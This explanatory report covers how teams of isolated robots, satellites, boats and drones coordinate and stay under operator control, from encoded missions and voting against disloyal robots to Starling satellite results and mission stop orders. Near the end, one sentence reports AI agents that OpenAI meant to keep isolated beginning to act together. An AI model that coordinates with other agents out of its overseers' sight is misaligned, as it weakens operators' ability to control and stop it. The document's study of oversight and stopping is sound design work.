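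A rejected tree does little harm if the commander is there to rephrase the command. If a robot translated a relayed order by itself and the tree were rejected, it would have no program, so it is safer to translate the order before the commander sends it.

An accepted tree can also be wrong. If the command is to approach a target and then turn red, a tree that turns the robot red first still passes the check, because it uses only approved actions. Majeed and Majid measured how closely the trees resembled reference trees, not whether robots completed the tasks. They used no real robots and did not test the safety classifier separately. The acceptance rates are therefore an upper limit on how often this system would do what the commander wanted.

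### Missions that robots cannot read

The robots in the flag task tell each other which events they have observed. If a robot believes any neighbour that reports an event, a single false report can mislead it. Castelló Ferrer, Hardjono and colleagues (2021), in *Secure and secret cooperation in robot swarms*, give the example of a robot that can ruin the mission by falsely reporting that a bridge is lowered. They also want to keep the mission secret from anyone who captures a robot, so no robot can carry a readable plan.

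Their solution uses a hash function, which turns any data into a short string of fixed length, in this case 32 bytes. The same data always produce the same hash, and even a small change produces a completely different one. The only known practical way to recover the data from the hash is to guess the data and check whether the hashes match.

Suppose the robots must do four tasks in order:

1. push block 1 to an assembly area;
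2. place block 2 on top of it;
3. check that a bridge is down;
4. push the finished tower across the bridge.

Before the mission, the operator hashes what a robot should sense for each task, such as "block 1", and what it should do, such as "push". Hashing these two hashes together gives one hash per task, $L_1$ to $L_4$. The operator then combines them in pairs:

$$A = H(L_1, L_2), \qquad B = H(L_3, L_4), \qquad R = H(A, B).$$

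This structure is called a Merkle tree, and $R$ is its root. Every robot receives the seven hashes, a total of 224 bytes, and starts with task 1.

A robot that comes across block 1 hashes what it senses and combines the result with the hash of each action it can perform. The combination with "push" gives $L_1$, so the robot pushes the block. A robot that comes across block 2 at this stage gets no match with $L_1$ and keeps searching.

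Suppose a robot has later completed task 2 and meets one that is still on that task. They compare task numbers, and the one that is behind asks for proof. The other sends four hashes: those of what it sensed and what it did, along with $L_1$ and $B$. The receiver calculates

$$L_2 = H(h_s, h_a), \qquad A = H(L_1, L_2), \qquad R = H(A, B),$$

where $h_s$ and $h_a$ are the hashes of the sensed data and the action. If the result equals the root it received before the mission, it marks task 2 as done and moves on to task 3. The receiver does not need to trust the sender and never sees the description of the task. If anyone has altered the data, the calculation gives a different root.

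However, the robots' software, not the hashes, enforces the order of the tasks. Every robot has all four task hashes from the start, so a robot with altered software could look for task 4 immediately. Loyal robots would still accept only proof of the task they were on.

Isolation can also delay a robot. If a robot has not received proof that task 1 is finished, it keeps looking for block 1 until it meets a robot that has the proof.

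### Foraging and building a maze

Castelló Ferrer and colleagues tested the method with e-pucks, robots 7 centimetres across, in a square arena 2.5 metres wide. In the foraging mission, a projector displayed coloured cells on the floor, and the robots had to deliver the colours to the centre in a secret order. The simulations used 1 to 16 robots and 2 to 8 colours, and the researchers repeated some of these settings with real robots.

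Every team finished within the 85-minute battery life. Larger teams were faster, and with eight or more robots, the number of colours had little effect on how long they took. Any robot could do whichever task came next, so these teams didn't depend on a particular member the way the numbered protocol depends on searcher 1.

In the second mission, 16 to 28 robots had to form the walls of a maze by stopping in 16 of the arena's 25 cells. The researchers ran 100 simulations and 15 real trials for each setting. Again, larger groups finished sooner, but adding robots beyond 24 made little further difference. The robots built the maze without knowing where its entrance and exit were.

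If all $r$ robots must confirm $n$ tasks, the total amount of data they exchange is at most

$$(r-1)\,n\,(\log_2 \hat n + 2) \times 32 \text{ bytes},$$

where $\hat n$ is $n$ rounded up to a power of 2. For 28 robots and 16 tasks, this is about 83 kilobytes. The real robots used 70, and the simulated ones 72. The total grows in proportion to the number of robots, but each robot's share stays at about 3 kilobytes.

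Longer missions are also feasible. Castelló Ferrer and colleagues calculated that for a LEGO model with 7,541 pieces, counting one task per piece, the tree would take up 235 kilobytes and each robot would exchange at most 3.39 megabytes. The small computer on an e-puck needed about a third of a second to build the tree and about two milliseconds to produce or check a proof.

The operator must know all the tasks and their order in advance. To change the mission, the operator has to distribute a new root, and the robots have to verify that it is genuine. A signed command could allow this, but a robot accepts proofs only for the old mission until it receives the new root.

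### What a captured robot could still reveal

Castelló Ferrer and colleagues argue that a captured robot reveals little because it has seen unencoded data only for the tasks it performed itself. They measure how evenly the tasks are spread among $S$ robots by

$$I_e = \frac{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}{\ln S},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of tasks that robot $i$ performed. If four robots do two of eight tasks each, the value is 1. If one does five and the others do one each, it is 0.77, and capturing the busiest robot reveals more than half the mission. In the foraging experiments, larger teams shared the work more evenly.

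But this measure does not account for guessing. The foraging mission had only eight possible colours and one action, "carry to target". A captor who knew this could calculate the eight hashes, compare them with those in the captured robot and recover the whole sequence. In the maze, 25 hashes would reveal every wall. The experiments show that robots can cooperate using encoded tasks, but in both missions a captor could easily have uncovered the secret.

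The same guesses would let a disloyal robot produce valid proofs for tasks that nobody had done. In the four-task mission, a robot that knows how the system works could hash "bridge down" without going to the bridge. Castelló Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that a valid proof does not guarantee a robot carried out the task. They suggest adding the robot's location to the hash or having other robots check the result. Adding the location helps only if a disloyal robot cannot guess it, so a second robot's check is the more convincing safeguard for important tasks.

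### Instructions with more than one path

A fixed sequence suits few missions outside the laboratory. *Secure Encoded Instruction Graphs for End-to-End Data Validation in Autonomous Robots* (Peña Queralta, Li and colleagues, 2020) replaces it with a graph that contains every permitted way of completing a mission. In the paper's main example, each node is the hash of a landmark and its position, and each link encodes the action that leads to the next landmark. A robot tries different combinations of what it senses and what it can do until one matches the graph. It can then follow whichever encoded route fits the situation.

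A hash can also include the time, which prevents an attacker from reusing the data later. If it includes the previous step, a robot cannot decode a task until it has the data from the one before, so the order no longer depends only on the software following the protocol. A robot can also return to an earlier node in the graph if it fails to find the next landmark in time.

Peña Queralta and colleagues demonstrated the idea with two encoded maps, using both simulated and real robots. They report that the trial and error took almost no time compared with processing the sensor data. This speed helps the robot, but it also makes guessing easy for a captor. Suppose a hash combines one of a million positions with one of 100 landmarks and one of 10 actions. A computer that tries a million combinations per second would try them all in about 17 minutes.

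More precise positions would make guessing slower, but the robot has to reproduce the data exactly. If it measures 2.51 metres where the operator encoded 2.50, the hash does not match and the robot cannot continue. Designers can round the measurements to avoid this, but a captor then has fewer combinations to try.

### Tokens that disloyal robots run out of

A hash can confirm that a robot knows an expected fact, but not that a new measurement is correct. Researchers at the Free University of Brussels have studied this problem with robots that must estimate how much of a floor is white. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system by Volker Strobel and colleagues in which the robots keep a blockchain, a shared record divided into blocks that each contain the hash of the previous block. Changing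 an old entry therefore invalidates every later block. The record also contains a smart contract, a program that all the robots run on the same data with the same result.

To submit an estimate, a robot must deposit tokens. The contract rewards the robot if its estimate is within 10 percentage points of the team's current average and gives it nothing otherwise. Robots that keep submitting bad estimates eventually run out of tokens and can no longer take part.

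Zakir and colleagues tested the limits of this system in simulation, on a floor that was 25 percent white. Eight honest robots still reached the right answer when a robot that always reported 0 percent joined every two minutes. But when half of the original eight were dishonest, they pulled the average towards zero, and honest robots that joined later could not correct it because their estimates counted as outliers.

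A subtler liar reads the rule and stays just inside it, reporting 9 points less than the current average. Suppose a share $b$ of the robots do this and the rest always report 25 percent. The average then settles at

$$25 - \frac{9b}{1-b}.$$

When a third of the robots lie, this is 20.5 percent, and the liars keep earning tokens. When slightly more than half lie, the honest estimates are more than 10 points from the average, so the honest robots run out of tokens instead. A fixed public threshold therefore lets disloyal members work out exactly how much they can lie.

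### Robots that vote on their own members

Zakir and colleagues replace the fixed threshold with a vote. Each robot privately decides which others it suspects, so a liar does not know what the others are looking for. Once half the team, and at least five robots, have proposed a removal, the contract opens a vote that lasts five blocks. It then expels any robot that appears on at least half of the submitted lists and has at least five votes against it.

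This system also admits new robots during the mission. They can submit estimates immediately but cannot vote until they have made a certain number of valid contributions. Zakir and colleagues compared waiting periods of one and ten estimates, with ten simulated runs for each setting. Every run started with 12 robots:

- In the first experiment, 4 of the 12 were disloyal, and every removal brought in three new robots, each with a 50 percent chance of being disloyal. With the subtler liars, about a third of the team remained disloyal, and the estimate stayed within 5 points of the true value. The longer waiting period identified more of these liars.
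- In the second experiment, all 12 were honest, but every newcomer was disloyal. The disloyal share rose as high as 80 percent with the longer waiting period and 100 percent with the shorter one. After the experimenters stopped adding robots, it fell below 33 percent with the longer period but stayed high with the shorter one.
- In the third experiment, half the newcomers were disloyal on average. The team nearly tripled in size and then shrank. With the longer period, it removed nearly all the subtler liars, but also many honest robots.

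The team could recover when 80 percent of its robots were disloyal only because most of the disloyal robots could not yet vote. This is consistent with Lamport and colleagues' limit of just under a third for unsigned messages, because most of the robots with a vote were still honest. A disloyal robot could submit ten accurate estimates and then start lying. Zakir and colleagues suggest that a robot's full history would expose this, but their program examines only recent estimates.

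The program treats three or more nearly identical estimates as a sign of collusion. Honest robots risk being mistaken for colluders because their estimates also become nearly identical as they approach the right answer.

Zakir and colleagues also ran the second experiment on real robots, once for each of the four combinations of liar and waiting period. Eight robots started in a one-square-metre arena, and the team could grow to 24. The numbers rose and fell much as they did in matching simulations, which suggests that the program works on real hardware. But four runs are too few to show how often it would expel the wrong robot.

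### Delay, memory and split networks

In the simulations, the robots checked for suspicious behaviour about every eight minutes. At most one new block could appear every 15 seconds, so the five-block vote took at least 75 seconds. A robot that started lying just after a check could influence the estimate for more than nine minutes. In practice, blocks often took longer because the robots could communicate only within 13 centimetres and had to wander into range of each other.

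Every robot also stores a copy of the record, which grows by up to 240 blocks an hour at one block every 15 seconds, whereas a Merkle tree stays the same size throughout the mission. Zakir and colleagues measured errors, removals and team size, but not memory use.

A split network causes more serious problems. Only the original robots can add blocks, and after adding one, each must wait until others have added several more before adding another. With 12 original robots, more than half must stay in contact for the record to keep growing. If they separate into two groups of six, each group can add a few blocks and then has to stop, so neither can expel anyone.

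The two groups have different records. When they meet again, the robots score each version based on which robots added its blocks, and keep the version with the higher total. If the discarded version included an expulsion, that expulsion doesn't count until the robots record it again. Expelling honest robots can also stop the record, which happened in the second experiment with the short waiting period. The disloyal robots then stayed because the others could no longer complete a vote.

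Poor contact can even decide the vote, since the contract counts only the lists it receives. Suppose 5 of the 12 voting robots are disloyal. They cannot expel anyone alone if all 12 robots submit lists, but if two honest robots are out of range, the disloyal robots submit five of the ten lists, which is enough to expel an honest robot. A team whose members will separate for long periods may do better to decide its membership before they leave, and admit newcomers only when most of the original robots are together.

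### An operator's signature for new roles

A loyal robot may also need to change roles during a mission, for example when its battery runs low. If the new role gives it access to medicine or weapons, the commander may not want the team to decide alone. *Governed Caste Reassignment in Heterogeneous Swarms* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies different rules depending on whether a robot gains or loses permissions.

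| Change of role | Example | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot loses permissions | From transport to patrol | A quorum of the robots |
| It gains permissions within limits set in advance | From patrol to transport | The operator, by countersigning the request |
| It enters a reserved role, or the other rules do not apply | Delivering medication | The operator, after examining the case |

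With $N$ robots, of which at most $f$ are disloyal, the quorum is $(N+f+1)/2$, rounded up. With ten robots, of which at most three are disloyal, the quorum is seven. Any two groups of seven share at least four members, so at least one loyal robot belongs to both.

The limits are relative to a starting role that the operator has approved, not to the robot's current role. If the starting role allows a load of 5 kilograms and the operator permits up to 3 more, the robot can move to a role that allows 8 kilograms but not to one that allows 9, even after working in a lighter role. If the limits were relative to the current role, the robot could move from 5 kilograms to 8 and then to 11.

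Each request also includes a signed reason, such as a reading from the battery sensor, and goes into a shared log that an inspector can check later. Qin and colleagues attacked their program in four ways: forging the operator's signature, inventing a reason, exceeding the limit in small steps, and giving up permissions in order to regain more. They made 7,500 attempts of each kind, and none succeeded. A version that checked only the operator's signature stopped the forged signatures but let the other three attacks through.

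Qin and colleagues say these results confirm that the program does what their proofs require. The proofs do not cover everything, however, and in their tests the program still accepted an old signed request when it was sent again. This is a serious gap for isolated agents. Sequence numbers and expiry times, as in signed orders, would help to close it.

In Qin and colleagues' simulated network, giving up permissions took 6 milliseconds with 10 robots and 17.7 with 100, compared with 2.1 and 4.8 without the checks. In another test, up to 100 separate programs on one computer kept identical logs even when one of them sent conflicting entries. The researchers used no physical robots.

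### Acting when the operator is out of reach

Qin and colleagues let the operator approve a limited amount of extra permission in advance. A robot can draw on this allowance without waiting for a reply, but needs a live signature once the allowance is used up. In their simulations, 70 to 72 percent of requests fell within the allowance. The share was 40 percent with half the allowance and 87 percent with twice the allowance. If the operator is out of reach, requests beyond the allowance wait until a deadline, after which the team follows a rule the operator chose beforehand.

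This arrangement is sensible for isolated robots, but the experiment did not fully test it. In the program, requests within the allowance carry the same operator signature as all other requests. The simulation therefore counted how often a robot would need a live reply, but did not demonstrate a way to approve requests without one.

A robot needs contact with others even to give up permissions, since in a team of ten it needs confirmation from seven. An isolated robot with a failing battery could stop using its permissions, but the others would still list it in its old role and might rely on it.

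How much to approve in advance depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose the operator would approve 95 percent of a robot's requests, an action the operator would approve is worth 1, and one the operator would refuse is worth $-c$. If the alternative is to do nothing, acting without asking is better on average as long as $0.95 > 0.05c$, or $c < 19$. This is probably true of carrying a slightly heavier load but not of giving a patient the wrong medicine.

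The calculation assumes that the robot has not been captured. An enemy who controls it can choose the 5 percent of actions that the operator would have refused, and a larger allowance lets the enemy take more of them before the operator regains contact. The protocol also controls only which roles the other robots recognize, so it cannot stop a captured robot from using its own motors.

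## Field trials and systems in use

Armies have long had to decide how much a subordinate may do without asking, because their units also lose contact with headquarters. Many have settled on an approach called mission command.

### Mission command

Under mission command, a commander tells subordinates the purpose of an operation, the result it should achieve and the limits they must respect, then lets them choose the means. The U.S. Army's 2012 doctrine defined it as exercising authority by "using mission orders to enable disciplined initiative within the commander's intent". A mission order specifies the result but not the method. Disciplined initiative means that subordinates may abandon a plan that no longer fits the situation, as long as what they do instead serves the purpose.

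Suppose the commander tells the three searchers to collect as much value as possible by nightfall, to stay on this side of the river, and to start with the sites worth 10, 9 and 8. If searcher 1 finds its site empty, it can go on to a fourth site worth 7 without asking, and the team collects 24 instead of 17. But if searcher 2's site is also empty, both may go to the fourth site, and the team then collects 15 instead of the 21 it could have had if one of them had gone to a fifth site worth 6.

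The searchers cannot tell from the purpose alone who should do what, so they also need a protocol agreed in advance, such as a separate fallback site for each. The small drawback is that if only searcher 2 finds its site empty, it goes to its own fallback site, worth 6, even though the one worth 7 is free.

Soldiers can rely on years of shared training to fill such gaps. The U.S. Army's 2019 doctrine includes competence, trust and shared understanding among its seven principles of mission command, and no single order can create these. But General Townsend admitted in the Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command* that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere" and that, for some, practice differed significantly from doctrine. Designers have to give robots whatever shared understanding they need before the robots leave.

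### Three dimensions of command

Military researchers compare command arrangements by who holds the right to decide, who may interact with whom, and who receives which information. *Agility C2 Approach Autonomy* (Alberts and Conley, 2015) applies this scheme to people, robots and software. It distinguishes automation, in which an agent makes selected decisions within specified rules, from autonomy, in which it makes decisions within the commander's intent. A searcher is automated in this sense if it follows the numbered protocol and autonomous if it may look for a better site.

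A NATO research group used the three dimensions to describe five arrangements, from the least to the most closely connected:

- In a conflicted arrangement, each unit pursues its own plan and may get in the others' way.
- In a de-conflicted one, the units divide up areas, times or tasks so that they do not interfere with each other.
- In a coordinated one, they also link some of their plans.
- In a collaborative one, they work from a shared plan.
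- In an "edge" arrangement, information and the right to decide are so widely spread that the members can synchronize their actions themselves.

Alberts and Conley conclude that no single arrangement, including the most connected one, suits every mission, and that conditions can make the actual arrangement very different from the intended one. For example, a team that plans to coordinate by radio may end up in a conflicted arrangement when the radios fail. If its members had also divided the area before leaving, they could fall back on a de-conflicted arrangement, which needs little contact. Alberts and Conley therefore recommend that units be able to use more than one arrangement and keep track of which one they are actually in.

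### Satellites that compute the same plan

NASA tested a closely connected arrangement in orbit. Its four small Starling satellites were launched in July 2023 and later flew 50 to 100 kilometres apart. In one onboard experiment, Distributed Spacecraft Autonomy, the satellites decided among themselves which GPS signals to observe. These signals change as they pass through the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper part of the atmosphere, so they can reveal short-lived features there.

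The experimenters allowed each satellite to select only a few GPS signals at a time, which gave the satellites a reason to divide the work. Adams, Frank and colleagues, in *Advancing Autonomy in Distributed Space Systems*, describe how each satellite solved the whole team's problem once a second. Let $o_{ij}$ be 1 if satellite $i$ observes GPS satellite $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $c_j$ be 1 if enough of the team, usually at least one member, observes $j$. The program looks for the plan that maximizes

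$$\alpha\sum_{i,j}\big[\beta\,r^e_{ij}+(1-\beta)\,r^x_{ij}\big]\,o_{ij}+(1-\alpha)\sum_j r^c c_j,$$

while keeping each satellite within its limit. The reward $r^e$ favours exploring widely, $r^x$ favours signals that show a high concentration of electrons, and $r^c$ favours covering every GPS satellite in view. The operators choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to set the balance between these aims.

The satellites exchanged state information and reward values, and each then carried out its own part of the plan it had computed. No satellite was in charge. As with Stone and Veloso's soccer players, the method works as long as every agent performs the same calculation on the same information.

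In flight, the satellites often had slightly different information. *Starling CubeSat Swarm Technology Demonstration Flight Results* (Miller, Adams and colleagues, 2024) reports that during a selected period in March 2024, all three participating satellites had the same plan in 893 of 2,709 one-second steps, or about a third of the time. The table shows their plans at one moment of disagreement, with the GPS satellites identified by number.

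| Plan computed by | Starling-2 observes | Starling-3 observes | Starling-4 observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-2 | 16, 17, 27, 30 | 8, 9, 14, 21 | 3, 4, 6, 7 |
| Starling-3 | 16, 17, 27, 30 | 9, 14, 21, 22 | 4, 6, 7, 8 |
| Starling-4 | 16, 17, 27, 30 | 8, 9, 14, 21 | 3, 4, 6, 7 |

Starling-3's plan assigned GPS satellite 8 to Starling-4, and Starling-4's plan assigned it to Starling-3, so neither selected it. One second earlier, all three plans had agreed. The team lost no data, because the limit was artificial and the satellites recorded every signal they received. Robots that divided up a search this way could leave a site unvisited.

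Such disagreements usually began when GPS satellites came into view or disappeared, when the rewards changed, or when a satellite's connection to the others changed. Miller and colleagues report that the plans took an average of 2.04 seconds and a maximum of 46 seconds to agree again, both far below the goal of five minutes. The average equals the 1,816 steps of disagreement divided by the 892 intervals between successive steps of agreement, many of which must have been zero seconds long. If the team calculated it that way, a typical disagreement lasted longer than two seconds, though still not long for this task.

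### When the links held and when they did not

The satellites were usually all within direct radio range of each other, so the team had trouble testing what happened without those links. To make messages travel through the middle satellite, the operators had to switch off one of its two antenna units. Messages then took two or three hops and typically still arrived in under a second.

The more serious failure was a hardware fault that limited what Starling-1 could receive from the ground, so it never got the software update it needed to take part. The other satellites could not pass the update on, because files larger than about 50 kilobytes did not arrive reliably over the links between them. Starling-1 therefore missed the whole experiment, even though the network could relay short messages and commands. During a later mission extension, the satellites repeatedly transferred 10-megabyte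 files, despite hour-long interruptions, by resending the pieces that had failed to arrive.

The flight showed that three satellites could plan jointly in this way in space. But it had no comparison condition, such as the same satellites following a fixed division of the GPS signals, so the agreement figures do not measure how much exchanging information improved the observations.

### Decisions that needed approval from the ground

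The satellites could choose which signals to observe without human approval, but they needed approval to manoeuvre. In a separate experiment on Starling, onboard software was supposed to plan the manoeuvres that kept the satellites in formation. People on the ground would then check each plan for possible collisions and send a final "go" or "no go". The plan and its execution were about 24 hours apart.

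The operators also set limits in advance. A plan for normal station-keeping could change the satellites' speed by at most 0.6 metres per second in total, and a single manoeuvre by at most 0.292. The software's first plan required 4.56 metres per second, more than seven times the total limit. Later plans required about 1.2 but still exceeded the limit for a single manoeuvre. An error in how the software calculated the satellites' orbits partly caused the problem.

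After the team switched to a different source of position data, the software produced plans that met every criterion. In a trial run with its control of the satellite disabled, however, the software sent its commands at the wrong times. People on the ground commanded every manoeuvre, and the satellites never executed one they had planned themselves. The checks prevented a demonstration but may have saved a good deal of propellant.

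Adams and colleagues also had less control over the joint planning experiment than they had intended. They had expected to reconfigure the satellites in real time, but after NASA handed part of the operations to the satellites' manufacturer, they had to finalise every command days ahead. They analysed data and prepared new commands on Monday and Tuesday, others checked and sent them on Wednesday and Thursday, and the software ran on Friday and Saturday. They could therefore revise their plans only about once a week, although the satellites could revise theirs every second. The satellites also had to turn off the radios between them whenever they were in contact with the ground.

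In one rehearsal, the team was asked to start everything 15 minutes later, which was extremely laborious because each satellite had a timeline of more than 300 commands. Afterwards, the team wrote a program to reschedule commands and detect conflicts between them.

### Boats that choose their own teams

The Starling satellites tried to agree on a complete plan. The uncrewed boats in *Census-Based Population Autonomy For Distributed Robotic Teaming* (Paine, Bizyaeva and Benjamin, 2025) agreed on much less. Each boat chose which group to join, such as those searching an area or those taking samples, and then planned its own movements.

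Each boat keeps an opinion $z_i$, which is positive if it leans towards one group and negative if it leans towards the other. With two groups, the rule for changing this opinion has the form

$$\dot z_i = -d\,z_i + u\,S\Big(\sum_k a_{ik} z_k\Big) + b_i.$$

The first term pulls the opinion back towards zero. The second adds up the neighbours' opinions, which is the "census" in the method's name. The function $S$ keeps the result from growing without limit. The last term, $b_i$, represents the boat's own information, such as the state of its battery.

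If the weights $a_{ik}$ between boats are positive, the boats tend to choose the same group. If the weights are negative, a boat whose neighbours favour searching becomes more likely to sample, so the boats spread out, as the three searchers need to. With a large enough $u$, the boats cannot all remain undecided.

Once a second, each boat sent its opinion in a message of 22 to 25 bytes, or at most 90 kilobytes an hour. The boats did not have to agree on a map or send each other their plans. If a neighbour's messages stopped for two seconds, a boat ignored that neighbour and continued with the opinions it still received. Each boat did all of this on a small, cheap computer. A station on shore monitored the boats but made none of the decisions.

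### Three tests on the water

In the first test, seven boats guarded a larger uncrewed vessel on the Charles River near Boston. They could patrol, wait nearby to save power, or approach an intruder. A boat's own information favoured responding more strongly as it got closer to an intruder, from not at all at 100 metres to the maximum at 25 metres.

Two boats acted as intruders, one of them steered by a person who was free to improvise. In each of five intrusions, the boats with the shortest distance to travel responded, which matched the assignment a central program would have made. Boats with fuller batteries also tended to take the more demanding patrols. However, the guarded vessel broadcast the intruders' positions to all the boats, so the test does not show how they would have divided the work if only some of them had received an intruder's position.

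Paine and colleagues also entered a three-boat team in games of capture the flag. It did well in two games on a lake, but the controlled comparison took place in simulation, where it won 89 percent of its games against a basic strategy and 65 percent against the best rule-based one. Against a copy of itself whose boats ignored each other's opinions, it won 50.6 percent, drew 11.7 and lost 37.7. The team's advantage over other teams therefore came mostly from how the individual boats moved and less from sharing opinions. Paine and colleagues suggest that sharing opinions might help more in larger teams.

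The third test came closest to isolation. Eight boats spent two hours at night searching two zones, each 300 by 350 metres, for simulated blooms and "sampling" them. The experimenters limited the boats' communication range to 160 metres, and no boat was in contact with all seven others throughout. One boat failed and later rejoined the mission. The others kept working without help from the operators.

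When one boat detected a simulated storm, all of them moved to the other zone. The experimenters had designed the boats to give more weight to their neighbours' opinions once one of them held a strong opinion, so that a warning would spread through the team. This is useful if the warning is right, but a faulty sensor or a boat sending deliberately false opinions could move the team just as easily. No boat sent deliberately false opinions in the tests, and the opinion rule, unlike W-MSR, has no step for discarding extreme values.

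This trial used an earlier, hand-tuned version of the method. Paine and colleagues tested the improved version in simulation, where it left fewer areas unsampled than a method that searched the same way but did not dynamically divide the boats into search and sampling groups.

### A network for civilian drones

Civilian drones that work in teams often have no direct link to each other. Fraunhofer IIS's *Innovation From Above* (2026), a press release from a German research institute, explains that they usually communicate through a mobile phone mast. If a disaster destroys the mast, the drones can no longer coordinate a search for survivors.

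The institute is developing a network that runs over Bluetooth, among other options, and needs no mast. Each drone sends out a short signal, called a heartbeat, every few seconds and keeps a table of the drones it has detected. If drone 1 has a message for drone 7 but cannot reach it, it passes the message to drone 2, which passes it on. The drones decide on board where to send a message next. A network alone cannot solve the separate problem of how the drones should divide up the search.

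The institute has demonstrated the network in simulation and is now running laboratory tests with Bluetooth devices. The system is not yet in use, and the institute expects to present a prototype in 2027. The claims that the network is cheap, energy-efficient and suitable for small drones come from its developer. A test with flying drones would also have to measure how often the tables are out of date, since a drone that moves out of range stays in its neighbours' tables until they detect that its heartbeats have stopped.

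### Military demonstrations

Public accounts of military trials are much less detailed. In October 2016, three US Navy aircraft released 103 small Perdix drones over California. The Department of Defense announced that the drones had made collective decisions and flown in formation, and that the group had no leader and could adjust when drones joined or left. The announcement described a demonstration and did not compare the drones with a group controlled in another way.

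In Arizona tests of DARPA's CODE programme, which the agency described in 2019, people at first supervised a group of uncrewed aircraft. DARPA reported that when communication became poor or failed, the aircraft continued to pursue the intent of the mission plan without live human direction. This resembles mission command, with software in the subordinate's place. DARPA's short public account does not show how well the aircraft would have handled a situation that the planners had not anticipated.

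Another DARPA programme, OFFSET, examined how one person could direct many drones and ground robots by giving tasks to groups of them. After the last field experiment, in 2021, the contractor Raytheon said that a single operator had controlled 130 real vehicles and 30 simulated ones. Raytheon was describing its own product, and the number of vehicles alone is weak evidence of how closely the operator could follow what each was doing.

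Press reports from 2025 described soldiers in Ukraine using software from the company Swarmer to coordinate small groups of drones, often about three at a time. This was wartime use rather than a demonstration, but the accounts came largely from the company and its users, and they did not compare these missions with similar ones flown without the software.

### Changing or stopping a mission

The Starling experiments gave the satellites more freedom where mistakes did less harm. A bad choice of GPS signals might waste a second of observation, while a bad manoeuvre could cause a collision. This approach, like the countersigned role changes in Qin and colleagues' system, works if dangerous actions can wait for a reply. It works badly when waiting is dangerous, for instance if a satellite discovers that it will hit another within the hour and the next contact with the ground is a day away.

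Clear limits then matter more than a good statement of the purpose. A simple program could check that the 4.56-metre-per-second plan broke a limit, so nobody had to judge whether the plan served the formation. A commander who gives a robot only a purpose may find it hard to tell afterwards whether a surprising action was initiative or a malfunction. But limits cover only the dangers that somebody foresaw, and tight limits can stop an isolated agent from doing what the commander would have wanted.

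Teams that cope well with losses can also be harder to stop. On the Charles River, the other boats kept working after one failed, which was useful there. But suppose a commander wants to end a mission of eight boats and can reach only three. If those three simply stop, the other five may treat them as broken down and take over their work. The boats therefore need a stop order that they can recognize and pass on, so that they can tell a recalled teammate from a lost one. The network that spread the storm warning could carry this order, provided the boats could check that it came from the commander.

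In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from each other began acting together, so isolation cannot replace the ability to stop a team.

Alberts and Conley leave open whether a commander's intent can change during a mission. For isolated agents, it can change only as fast as they can hear about it. If no message can reach them, the commander has to settle any change before they leave, for example by giving them an order that expires. The Starling satellites agreed on new plans within seconds, but Starling-1 never received the software that would have let it join them.
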